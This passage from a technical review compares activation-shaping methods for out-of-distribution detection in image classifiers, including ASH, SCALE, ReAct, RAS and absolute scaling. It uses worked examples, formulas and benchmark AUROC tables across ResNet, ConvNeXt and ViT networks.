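Keeping the top two features of the peaked vector gives r = 8/7, or about 1.14, and a factor of about 3.1. For the even vector, r = 8/4.8, or about 1.67, and the factor is about 5.3.

| Method | Peaked vector after shaping | Energy score | Even vector after shaping | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | (5, 2, 0, 0) | 7.0 | (2.6, 2.2, 0, 0) | 4.8 |
| ASH-B | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8.0 | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8.0 |
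| ASH-S | (15.7, 6.3, 0, 0) | 22.0 | (13.8, 11.6, 0, 0) | 25.4 |
| SCALE | (15.7, 6.3, 3.1, 0) | 25.1 | (13.8, 11.6, 9.5, 7.4) | 42.4 |

Pruning alone gives the higher score to the peaked vector, whereas ASH-S and SCALE give it to the even one, as ReAct did. SCALE separates the two most clearly because the even vector gets the larger factor and also keeps its smaller activations. ASH-B can't separate them because they have the same total and the same two leading neurons. Guglielmo and Masana list a different constant for ASH-B, the average of the kept activations, which would produce 3.5 and 2.4 here instead of 4 and 4.

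The factor r measures how evenly the total activation is spread across features. With non-negative features, r is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the kept activations make up the whole total. If all features are equal and half of them are kept, r is 2. In their Neural Activation Prior, Wan and colleagues expect ID images to produce concentrated responses. Their prior doesn't conflict with this measure because it concerns positions within one channel, while r compares different channels.

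Multiplying all the features by ten leaves r unchanged. SCALE would therefore give (50, 20, 10, 0) an energy score of about 251, compared with 25.1 for the original peaked vector, and rate it as far more familiar. ReAct with a cap of 2.5 reduces the same vector to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0), which scores 7.5. The two methods agree on peaked and even vectors of similar size, but only ReAct limits the effect of abnormally large features.

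Djurisic and colleagues found that multiplying the kept activations by r instead of exp(r) lowered the average AUROC of ASH-S on the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 95.12% to 92.31%. The exponential increases the relative difference between images' scaling factors. In the worked example, the larger factor is 1.46 times the smaller with r and 1.69 times the smaller with exp(r).

Setting a separate threshold for each image also matters. With a single threshold from the training data, the AUROC fell to 87.75% at the same pruning level. If a fixed threshold of 2.1 replaced the top-two rule, the peaked vector would keep only the 5, giving r = 1.6, while the even vector would still have r = 1.67. The factors would be about 5.0 and 5.3, and most of the separation would disappear.

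Another test replaced the activations that survived pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the activations removed, the energy score reached an AUROC of 90.80%, compared with 86.17% for unedited features. The random values contain no information about the image, so the improvement must come from which neurons remain. An activation code records the same information, but a code-based detector compares the pattern with stored training patterns. ASH instead passes it through the final layer, where it produces a high logit if the neurons support the same class.

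### Why scaling might help and pruning might hurt

Djurisic and colleagues left the success of ASH largely unexplained. Xu and colleagues offer an argument based on two premises about the features. One is that the penultimate activations of ID and OOD inputs follow rectified Gaussian distributions, that is, Gaussians with their negative values set to zero. The other is that the mean is larger relative to the spread for ID inputs:

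μ_ID / σ_ID > μ_OOD / σ_OOD.

Their evidence for the Gaussian shape is a chi-square test. The average p-values range from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet, and they take values above 0.05 as confirmation. This is weak support, because failing to reject a distribution doesn't establish it, and p-values for truly Gaussian activations should average about 0.5. The premise about means and spreads has better support. In Xu and colleagues' plots, ID activations have a higher ratio of mean to spread, and the wide variation that Sun, Guo and Li found on OOD images would also lower that ratio for OOD inputs.

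The next step links this ratio to r. In a Gaussian distribution, the values above the pth percentile have an average of μ + σC(p), where

C(p) = φ(q_p) / (1 − p)

and q_p is the pth percentile of the standard normal distribution. If few activations are negative before the ReLU, their share of the total is therefore about

Q_p / Q ≈ (1 − p)(1 + C(p) · σ/μ).

A higher ratio μ/σ makes the top activations' share of the total smaller and r larger. At the 85th percentile, C(p) is about 1.55. With μ/σ = 3, the top 15% of activations hold 22.8% of the total and r is 4.4. With μ/σ = 2, they hold 26.7% and r is 3.8. Because the scaling factor is the exponential of r, it is almost twice as large in the first case. Stronger rectification changes these values, but r remains larger for the group with the higher μ/σ, provided the threshold is above zero for both groups.

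Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning brings the energy scores of ID and OOD inputs closer together, because the share it removes, 1 − Q_p/Q, is larger for ID inputs. They also conclude that scaling moves the scores apart, because it multiplies ID features by a larger factor. The two vectors behave this way if the even one stands for an ID input, because pruning removes 40% of its total but only 12.5% of the peaked vector's.

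In Xu and colleagues' tests, scaling worked better as the percentile rose to about 85, but less well at very high percentiles. They attribute this partly to a fall in C(p) beyond the 95th percentile. But under the formula, C(p) keeps rising, from 2.06 at the 95th percentile to 2.67 at the 99th, so this can't be the reason. They also suggest, more plausibly, that r becomes unreliable because so few features determine Q_p. Of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, only about 102 determine it at the 95th percentile and about 20 at the 99th.

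The step from total activation to energy is the weakest. In the worked example, a lower total means a lower logit because every feature has a weight of 1, but in a real network a small activation can raise one logit and lower another. For this step, Xu and colleagues rely on Sun, Guo and Li's argument, which assumes positive sums of weights.

The experimental results on pruning also conflict. Xu and colleagues report that pruning alone lowers AUROC steadily as it removes more activations. Djurisic and colleagues found that removing the lowest 60% of activations raised the energy score's average AUROC from 86.17% to 89.04% on a ResNet-50 and from 84.91% to 87.34% on a MobileNetV2. Different OOD sets may account for some of the disagreement, but pruning doesn't always lower AUROC. Guglielmo and Masana found that the premise about ratios also fails in three of the four main OpenOOD setups. The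 case for scaling is therefore stronger than the case against pruning, and both depend on the network and the data.

### Deriving a shaping function

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* approaches the problem from the other direction. It starts with assumed distributions for ID and OOD activations and searches for the function that best separates them. Let Z be the original activation of one neuron, Z̃ the shaped one, and Y a variable that records whether the input is ID or OOD. The search minimises

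L = −D(Z̃) + α[I(Z; Z̃) − βI(Z̃; Y)],

where D(Z̃) is the KL divergence between the shaped ID and OOD distributions, added up in both directions, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards separation. The bracketed terms, known as the information bottleneck, penalise Z̃ for preserving details of Z unless they help to identify OOD inputs. The constant α sets the strength of this compression and β the value of information about Y.

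The derivation treats neurons as independent and models Z̃ as a Gaussian variable whose mean and spread depend on Z. The mean then plays the role of f. For a Gaussian ID distribution, numerical optimisation produced different shapes depending on the assumed OOD distribution:

- With a Gaussian OOD distribution, the function rises for small activations. At large ones, it becomes flat under strong compression, as in ReAct, and slopes downwards under weak compression.
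- With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the function sets small activations to zero, then jumps and rises. The jump resembles the threshold in ASH.
- With an inverse Gaussian distribution, which places OOD activations mostly far from the ID mean, the result is similar to the Laplace case.

Clipping gives all large activations the same value, and pruning does the same for small ones. Both therefore compress the activations, and which one is useful depends on where the two distributions differ. Xu and colleagues claim that pruning hurts, but they assume Gaussian OOD activations, while the zero region in the information-theoretic derivation appears for heavier tails. This difference helps to reconcile the two results. Xu and colleagues also study the effect on the energy score, whereas the derivation optimises the activations without assuming a particular score.

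Because the OOD distribution is unknown in practice, the framework uses a function of three straight segments that can imitate all of these shapes. Its seven parameters control the heights and slopes of the segments, the size of the jump and the two breakpoints. The breakpoints are quantiles of the ID features, so they adjust to each network's activation range. One such function sets activations below 1.5 to zero, leaves those up to 2.5 unchanged and clips larger ones to 2.5. It turns the peaked vector into (2.5, 2, 0, 0) and the even one into (2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 0), with energy scores of 4.5 and 6.5.

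An automated search chooses the seven parameters by maximising AUROC on ID and OOD validation images. The theory narrows the choice of functions, but the method still depends on example outliers. The theory also can't produce SCALE, because its derivation shapes each activation using only that activation's value, whereas SCALE's factor depends on all of an image's features.

### Which neurons and directions to keep

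ASH keeps the largest activations, whether or not they matter for the predicted class. LINe (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) instead selects neurons by importance, and it also clips large activations. According to *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), LINe uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes to each class, and builds its masks from these values.

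Computing these values requires training data. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a simpler rule that takes each feature's importance directly from the weights of the final layer, so it needs no training data.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in an output from adding that feature, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. For a linear layer in which absent features count as zero, the order makes no difference, and the value is W_ci a_i, the feature's own contribution to the logit of class c. Suppose the four features of the peaked vector have weights of 0.1, 1, 0.9 and 0.2 for the predicted class. ASH keeps the activations 5 and 2 because they are the largest, whereas a mask that keeps the two features with the highest weights leaves 2 and 1. The mask removes the activation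 of 5, which adds only 0.5 to the predicted class's logit but might raise the logit of another class and so inflate the energy score.

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, select directions in feature space instead of single neurons. They point out that changes in the activations can alter which ones are largest without affecting the final layer's output. A shaping method may therefore treat two inputs differently even though the classifier gives the same output for both, as with the peaked and even vectors. They argue that this sensitivity, which has looked like an advantage so far, can interfere with the detection of near-OOD inputs.

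The ActSub method applies a singular value decomposition to W to rank directions in feature space by how strongly they affect the logits. It treats the leading k directions as decisive and the rest as insignificant, with k set so that the two parts of the training features have similar average lengths. It then shapes only the decisive part before computing energy. In the worked example, only the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) affects the logits, so both vectors have the decisive part (2, 2, 2, 2) and get the same shaped score.

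The insignificant parts, (3, 0, −1, −2) and (0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6), still differ. ActSub compares their directions with those of training images, raises the resulting similarity score to a power, and multiplies it by the shaped energy score. It therefore uses the information that the final layer discards, much as ViM does with its residual.

### A separate percentile for each input: AdaSCALE

SCALE uses the same percentile for every image, whereas *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) varies it according to a rough estimate of how unfamiliar the image is. The estimate relies on the observation that small changes to an image shift its strongest activations more if the image is OOD.

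AdaSCALE picks the 5% of pixel values with the least influence on the predicted logit, changes each by 0.5 and runs the network again. It then adds up the absolute changes in the strongest 1% of the original activations to get a shift D. A correction term C adds up the perturbed values of the strongest 5%, and the combined estimate is

U = 10D + C.

The correction tends to be higher for ID images, so it pushes U in the wrong direction. Regmi still includes it to stop the shift from producing extreme scaling factors that outweigh the logits. The correction raised average AUROC across eight networks from 78.07% to 80.50% on near-OOD sets and from 89.18% to 92.73% on far-OOD sets.

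The method next computes F, the share of ID validation images whose estimate is no higher than U, and sets the percentile to

p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min).

With limits of 60 and 90, an apparently familiar image with F = 0.1 gets the 87th percentile, while a suspicious one with F = 0.9 gets the 63rd. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in Q_p, so r increases. If the even vector keeps only its top activation, r is 8/2.6, or 3.08, and the factor is about 21.7, compared with 5.3 when it kept two. If the peaked vector keeps its top three, r is 1 and the factor is 2.7, compared with 3.1 when it kept two.

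A bad estimate can also widen the gap in the wrong direction. In Regmi's tests with a ResNet-50, the shift alone reached an AUROC of only 72.32% on near-OOD sets. It helps because it adds evidence that neither the logits nor r contains. Ten ID validation images are enough to compute F with little loss, but the extra run takes time. AdaSCALE takes 2.91 times as long as SCALE when it uses gradients to choose the pixels and 1.56 times as long when it chooses them at random. Regmi found that random choice works about as well.

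### The effect on classification accuracy

A common objection to shaping is that predictions from the edited features are less accurate. Djurisic and colleagues report that ReAct lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but they compare its 73.75% with their own baseline of 76.13%. The loss is 1.3 points against Sun, Guo and Li's baseline of 75.08%. ASH-S lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 76.01% when it prunes 65% of the activations and to 74.98% when it prunes 90%.

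SCALE avoids nearly all of this loss because multiplying every feature by the same positive number keeps the products Wa in the same order. Xu and colleagues conclude that predictions never change, but their formula leaves the constants b unscaled, so a prediction can change when two classes have close logits. Suppose two classes have products of 2.0 and 1.9 and constants of 0 and 0.2. The second class has the higher logit, 2.1 to 2.0. After scaling by 3.1, the first class has the higher logit, 6.2 to 6.09. Zöngür and colleagues find the constants insignificant in practice. A version of AdaSCALE that multiplies the logits by r² prevents these changes completely.

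Sun, Guo and Li suggest classifying with the original features, which guarantees the original accuracy for any shaping method. If the edit comes after the penultimate layer, the only extra work is a second multiplication by the final layer's weight matrix W, about two million products for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An edit in an early block would require running most of the network twice.

Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH at different points in the ImageNet ResNet-50, pruning 90% of the activations each time. Their results suggest there is little reason to edit early layers.

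| Place of the edit | Version | AUROC | ID accuracy with edited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Energy alone | 86.17% | 76.13% |
| Block 1 | ASH-P | 59.46% | 28.57% |
| Block 2 | ASH-P | 81.45% | 62.78% |
| Block 3 | ASH-P | 85.83% | 75.36% |
| Block 3 | ASH-S | 41.39% | 5.21% |
| Block 4 | ASH-S | 92.11% | 75.83% |
| After the penultimate layer | ASH-S | 95.12% | 74.98% |

A second pass with unedited features would restore the accuracy in every row but wouldn't improve the AUROC. In the first three blocks, shaping detected OOD images less well than plain energy did. The drop from ASH-P to ASH-S in block 3 also shows that rescaling is much riskier there than just before the final layer. Layers after block 3 apply further nonlinear operations to the enlarged activations, whereas the final layer only multiplies them by W and adds b.

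## When activation shaping depends on the network

Most of the evidence for ASH and SCALE comes from networks such as ResNet-50, whose penultimate-layer features are never negative. Their performance on other networks depends on how ID and OOD images spread activation across neurons and on whether any features are negative.

### Testing SCALE's condition

SCALE's factor is larger for ID images only if their strongest activations hold a smaller share of the total. Xu and colleagues derived this from the assumption that ID activations have a higher mean relative to their spread. Guglielmo and Masana tested the assumption and its consequence on the four main OpenOOD setups, which use a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each percentile p, they computed

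Γ(p) = (Q_p/Q)_OOD − (Q_p/Q)_ID,

where Q is the total activation and Q_p the part above the percentile. A positive Γ favours scaling and a negative one favours pruning.

The peaked vector (5, 2, 1, 0) and the even vector (2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4) illustrate both cases. The top two activations make up 87.5% of the total in the peaked vector and 60% in the even one. If the even vector belongs to the ID image, Γ is 0.275 and SCALE ranks the two correctly, with energy scores of 42.4 for ID and 25.1 for OOD. If the peaked vector belongs to the ID image instead, Γ is −0.275 and SCALE ranks them incorrectly, but pruning alone ranks them correctly, with scores of 7.0 for ID and 4.8 for OOD.

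In three of the four setups, the assumption failed and Γ was negative at most percentiles. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that pruning separates ID from OOD images better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles. The size of the advantage varies with p, and near Γ = 0 the two methods work almost equally well.

Guglielmo and Masana also sorted each image's activations by size and averaged the values at each rank across images. The strongest activations were weaker on OOD images than on ID images in the three ResNet-18 setups, but stronger on the ImageNet ResNet-50, so ImageNet is probably the setup that meets SCALE's condition. The OOD images can't explain the difference, since ImageNet-200 and ImageNet share the same OOD test sets. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the model is the cause, though the two networks also differ in their number of classes.

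The detection results fit this analysis only partly. On CIFAR-10, SCALE lowered the AUROC of the energy score from 90.00% to 85.18%, while pruning with ASH-P did better at 89.47%. But on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet, SCALE beat both plain energy and ASH-P. At least two of those three setups violate the condition, so scaling can help even where it should hurt according to the theory. This may be because Γ was negative at most percentiles but not all, and the reported results use each method's best percentile. The test is therefore stronger evidence against Xu and colleagues' explanation of scaling than against scaling itself.

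### Features with negative values

SCALE has a more serious problem on networks whose penultimate features can be negative. These include ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network), vision transformers such as ViT-B/16, and EfficientNet (a family of compact convolutional networks). Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and only two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have purely non-negative features. The others use GELU or SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that can output small negative values. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) point out in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a normalisation layer in ViT and Swin also centres the features around zero.

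Suppose an image has the features (3, 2, −2, −2.5). Their sum is 0.5 and the top two sum to 5, so r = Q/Q_p is 0.1 and SCALE's factor exp(r) is about 1.1. With rectified features, r is at least 1 and the factor is at least 2.7. If the last feature falls to −3.5, the total becomes −0.5, r becomes −0.1, and SCALE shrinks the features, multiplying them by about 0.9. With negative features, r depends mainly on how much the positive and negative values cancel, and it is a poor measure of how evenly the activation is spread. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, Kim and colleagues found that r no longer separated ID from OOD images and could even be larger for OOD images.

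Pruning causes a separate problem because ASH removes the lowest values, which deletes strongly negative features along with those near zero. A feature of −2.5 with a weight of −1 adds 2.5 to a logit, and pruning removes that contribution. On ViT-B/16, ASH-P reached an AUROC of only 22.32%, about the same as ASH-S at 22.68%. ASH-P doesn't use r, so the broken ratio can't fully explain why ASH fails. Guglielmo and Masana list ASH-P as applicable to transformers, but their result is evidence against using it there.

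ASH-P's AUROC on ViT-B/16 is so far below 50% that reversing the sign of its score would raise the AUROC to 77.68%, above the 72.35% of plain energy. But one would need example outliers to know to reverse it.

### Repairing the scaling factor

The simplest repair is to set negative features to zero before computing r. Kim and colleagues credit this to LTS, a method that scales the logits directly. They object that it discards everything the negative features contain, and they use absolute values instead:

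r_abs = Σ_i |a_i| / Σ_{i ∈ T} |a_i|,

where T contains the features whose absolute values exceed the pth percentile of all the absolute values. The factor exp(r_abs) then multiplies the original features, which keep their signs. For (3, 2, −2, −2.5), keeping the top two values, the three versions give very different factors.

| Version | Total | Top two | r | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SCALE | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
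| Negative features set to zero | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Absolute values | 9.5 | 5.5 | 1.73 | 5.6 |

All three versions are identical on rectified features. Kim and colleagues chose absolute values because, on several networks with negative features, OOD images produced more extreme values on both sides of zero. These extreme values increase the top features' share of the total, which lowers r_abs for OOD images.

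They then add a term for conflicting evidence. Feature i contributes W_ci a_i to the logit of the predicted class c. Let C_p be the sum of the positive contributions and C_n the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The anti-coherence of the input is

A = C_n / (C_p + C_n),

and the method replaces r_abs with

r_anti = r_abs − λA,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one image's contributions are 3, 1, 1 and −1 and another's are 5, 3, −3 and −1. Both give a logit of 4, but A is 1/6 for the first image and 1/3 for the second. With equal r_abs and λ = 1, the first image gets a factor about 18% larger. OOD images tended to have a higher A on all the networks that Kim and colleagues plotted.

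They consider only the predicted class because scaling makes the largest logit dominate the energy score. If the constants b are zero, multiplying the features by exp(r) also multiplies every gap between logits by exp(r), and the other classes soon contribute almost nothing. On ResNet-50, the largest logit made up an average of 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images before scaling, and at least 99.9% for both afterwards. SCALE's score is therefore close to exp(r) · z_max, where z_max is the largest logit before scaling.

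The table shows average AUROCs on the five OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet, two near and three far. All seven networks have negative features. Swin, DeiT and BEiT are transformers.

| Network | Energy | SCALE | Negatives set to zero | Absolute values | With anti-coherence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 64.20% | 63.58% | 76.06% | 77.51% | 83.29% | 86.74% |
| SwinV2-B | 72.82% | 51.24% | 76.72% | 81.05% | 85.06% | 87.99% |
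| ViT-B/16 | 72.05% | 68.31% | 78.73% | 81.59% | 82.92% | 86.77% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.63% | 64.32% | 79.62% | 81.45% | 86.32% | 87.30% |
| DeiT3-B | 77.71% | 80.49% | 80.19% | 80.49% | 83.44% | 86.76% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.60% | 50.79% | 67.30% | 80.89% | 82.52% | 83.44% |
| BEiTv2-B | 78.72% | 66.84% | 75.38% | 81.17% | 86.00% | 88.67% |

Taking absolute values works better than setting negatives to zero on every network. The improvement is largest on EfficientNet-B1, at 13.6 points, but the argument about extreme values on both sides of zero doesn't apply there, because SiLU never outputs anything below about −0.28. On DeiT3-B, absolute values left SCALE's AUROC unchanged and appeared to make r separate the two groups less well. These results seem to support using absolute values more than they support the explanation for why it helps.

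Anti-coherence added between 1.3 and 5.8 points on these networks, though it also raised the FPR95 on ViT-B/16 from 61.10% to 63.18%. On three ImageNet networks with rectified features, it added at most 0.6 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that SCALE already captures most of the useful information there. But knowing whether the features are rectified is not enough to predict how much the penalty will help, because the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 also has rectified features, and on it the penalty raised SCALE's AUROC from 86.21% to 91.62%. On CIFAR-100 the method did worse than several baselines, and Kim and colleagues suspect the small number of images per class is the cause.

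Without feature normalisation, Mahalanobis distance has a higher AUROC than the repaired method on all seven networks with negative features, by 0.9 to 3.9 points. On the three ImageNet networks with rectified features, its AUROC is 18 to 36 points lower than the repaired method's. On networks with negative features, the repair is therefore most useful to someone who has the classifier but not the labelled training images that Mahalanobis distance needs.

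### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), avoids the ratio by keeping the order of an image's activations and replacing their values with typical ones. It first sorts the penultimate features of each training image by size, then averages them across images at each rank. This gives a reference profile with the average largest activation, the average second largest, and so on. For a new image, RAS ranks the neurons by activation and replaces each activation with the profile value for its rank. It then passes the new features through the final layer and computes the energy score.

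For example, two training images with features (6, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 1) become (6, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 1) after sorting, so the profile is (5, 2.5, 1). If a new image has features (1, 9, 2), its second neuron is the strongest and gets 5, its third gets 2.5 and its first gets 1, so the edited features are (1, 5, 2.5).

The paper's text describes sorting in ascending order, but its algorithm ranks the new image's features from largest to smallest. Either order gives the same results if both steps use it. Building the profile in ascending order and ranking the new image in descending order would give the strongest neuron the smallest value, which is clearly not the intention.

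After the edit, every image has the same set of values, arranged differently among the neurons. The features (10, 90, 20) would also become (1, 5, 2.5), so abnormally large activations can't inflate the score. RAS can also handle negative features, because it only needs to sort them. The energy score now depends only on how well the order of the neurons matches the weights of the classes. However, RAS discards all information about how evenly an image spreads its activation. The peaked and even vectors have the same order, so RAS makes them identical, whereas SCALE and ReAct separate them.

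To see where the benefit comes from, Guglielmo and Masana tested two partial versions. One only lowers activations above the profile, and the other only raises those below it. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with plain energy.

| ID set | Only raising | Only lowering | Full RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.88 | +1.16 | +1.53 |
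| ImageNet-200 | +1.86 | +1.01 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.17 | +2.01 | +2.86 |

ReAct only lowers activations, but these results show that raising low ones can also help. The exception is CIFAR-10, where full RAS loses most of the benefit of lowering activations. On MNIST and SVHN, it reduced AUROC by 2 to 3 points.

RAS helps mainly because it makes the scores less variable. On ImageNet-200, it reduced the standard deviation of the energy scores from 4.57 to 1.98 for ID images and, on average, from 2.23 to 1.58 for OOD images. The ID and OOD scores therefore overlapped less, even though the gap between their averages narrowed from 5.5 to 3.6.

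RAS has no settings to tune and needs no labels. A few ID images are enough to build a profile that improves on energy, and they need not come from the training set. Separate profiles for each class didn't help on ImageNet. Sorting adds little computing time. In a timing test on a ResNet-18, RAS took 6% longer than plain energy and SCALE took 5% longer. Classifying with the edited features lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points on the eight combinations of network and ID set tested.

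### Results across eight networks

Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with the other shaping methods on those eight combinations. They report the other methods at their best settings, which favours those methods. Each AUROC below is an average over all the near and far OOD sets. Far sets outnumber near ones by three to two on ImageNet and four to two on CIFAR, so they count more in the averages.

| ID set and network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
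|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.31% | 89.47% | 77.50% | 82.90% | 85.18% | 90.24% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.52% | 80.34% | 79.79% | 81.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.13% | 88.02% | 89.24% | 90.51% | 90.29% | 89.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 85.44% | 88.75% | 89.68% | 90.42% | 86.55% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 63.24% | 47.50% | 56.18% | 59.05% | 83.78% |
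| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | 31.68% | 31.01% | 32.59% | 60.10% | 83.31% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 16.89% | 65.33% | 26.86% | 65.22% | 84.86% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | 22.32% | 52.57% | 22.68% | 68.64% | 81.48% |

SCALE is the best method on the ResNet-50 but does worse than plain energy on three of the four networks with negative features. The versions of ASH differ too much to be summarized by a single figure. On ConvNeXt-B, for example, ASH-B is 38 points ahead of ASH-S. ReAct is the only older shaping method in the table that improves on energy on all four networks with negative features. It neither computes a ratio nor removes negative features, which probably explains its stability.

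RAS never falls below 81%, but it is not always the best choice. Guglielmo and Masana's claim that it outperforms every other method except on the ResNet-50 is true of FPR95 but not of AUROC, on which ASH-S and SCALE lead on ImageNet-200 and ReAct leads slightly on EfficientNet-B0. On the ResNet-50, RAS is nearly four points behind SCALE. That network probably meets SCALE's condition, so the spread of its activations carries useful information that RAS removes.

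The supplementary results include AdaSCALE, a version of SCALE that adapts the percentile to each image. One of its two variants has a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight setups, including 82.39% on ViT-B/16, while RAS has the lowest FPR95 in six. A method can therefore scale features and still do well on networks with negative feature values. RAS is simpler, because AdaSCALE needs an extra run of the network and has settings to tune.

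Shaping methods look better on transformers than they are when they are compared only with each other. On ViT-B/16, the maximum softmax probability reaches 81.03%, almost as high as RAS, while ViM reaches 86.51% and Mahalanobis distance 87.18%. Much of RAS's improvement on this network comes from compensating for the weakness of the energy score.

RAS can also prepare features for other scores. Applied before a Mahalanobis distance, it serves the same purpose as dividing by the norm, since it gives all the feature vectors the same length. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it cut the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 79.5% to 50.0%, while normalisation (MDS++) cut it only to 72.9%. On a Swin transformer, the two methods were close, at 37.6% and 38.9%. Guglielmo and Masana say that RAS consistently improves results whatever the score, but it lowered ViM's AUROC on ImageNet from 84.29% to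 82.47%.

The RAS and absolute scaling papers don't test each other's methods, but their results can be roughly compared because both test plain energy on some of the same types of network and report similar AUROCs for it. Absolute scaling with anti-coherence has an AUROC about 1.5 points higher than RAS on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, and about 4 points higher on ResNet-50. The FPR95 figures are harder to compare. For energy on ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report 50.46% and Kim and colleagues report 64.91%, although the AUROCs differ by only 0.3 points. The papers may treat different groups as positive, which would change what FPR95 measures.

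### Predicting which detector suits a network

One can try to predict from the network which method to use, instead of looking for a method that works on every network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, with four sets of small images as ID data. It grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text.

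Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The detector accepts inputs from the highest score to the lowest. At each point, the generalised risk is the share of all inputs that the detector has accepted but should have rejected. Their OOD tests leave out ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so only the OOD images should be rejected. The ten example scores used earlier to explain AUROC give an AUGRC of 0.145, and a perfect ordering would give 0.125. For a fixed mixture of ID and OOD images, AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC, but its value also depends on the share of OOD images.

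On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were among the best scores for near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on more distant ones. The fine-tuned transformers did not show this shift, and scores based on residuals, like the one in ViM, were among the best at every distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to cluster each class tightly around its mean and to align its final-layer weights with those means. The VGG-13 networks were much closer to this state than the transformers.

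None of the 22 scores in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's main rankings is a shaping method, so those rankings don't show which networks suit shaping. They test ReAct and ASH-S separately on the convolutional networks, as edits applied before other scores. They also test an edit of their own, which removes the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features. On the convolutional networks, using one set of directions for all classes improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. It also helped NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with a logit score, whereas directions specific to each class gave NNGuide no benefit or made it worse. On the transformers, directions specific to the predicted class worked best for some scores and improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons. This supports the view that the same kind of edit can help on one network and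 hurt on another, even when it involves neither clipping nor a ratio of sums.

They then trained a simple model to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from eight measurements of neural collapse, without any OOD data for that network. They fitted the model on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They measured how far the best detector on each shortlist fell short of the best detector overall. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlists reduced this shortfall by 55% on near, 75% on mid and 80% on far OOD sets.

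These figures overstate what a user would gain. A shortlist contained about eight of the 22 detectors, and its score was that of its best detector, which the user would still have to identify. The reduction is about 36% on near and mid sets and 65% on far ones when measured against random shortlists of the same size, which are a fairer comparison. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

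## Results on clearly different images

Liu and colleagues compared NAC-UE with 21 other post-hoc detectors on far-OOD images. NAC-UE had the highest average AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. However, its CIFAR-100 average includes a poor result on one of the four test sets, and its lead on ImageNet depends on averaging over two networks.

### Average scores on three benchmarks

The table gives the average AUROC over four far-OOD sets for CIFAR and three for ImageNet. Liu and colleagues averaged their CIFAR results over three separately trained networks. Kim and colleagues reran several logit and shaping detectors in 2026 and used one network. The ImageNet results come from one copy of each network.

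| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC-UE | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% | 93.16% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
| ASH | 78.49% | 80.58% | 95.74% | 51.55% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
| ReAct | 90.42% | 80.39% | 93.67% | 85.69% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Energy | 91.21% | 79.77% | 89.46% | 78.98% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
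| Maximum softmax probability | 90.73% | 77.76% | 85.23% | 86.04% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
| ViM | 93.48% | 81.70% | 92.68% | 92.84% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.96% | 82.40% | 90.18% | 90.81% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
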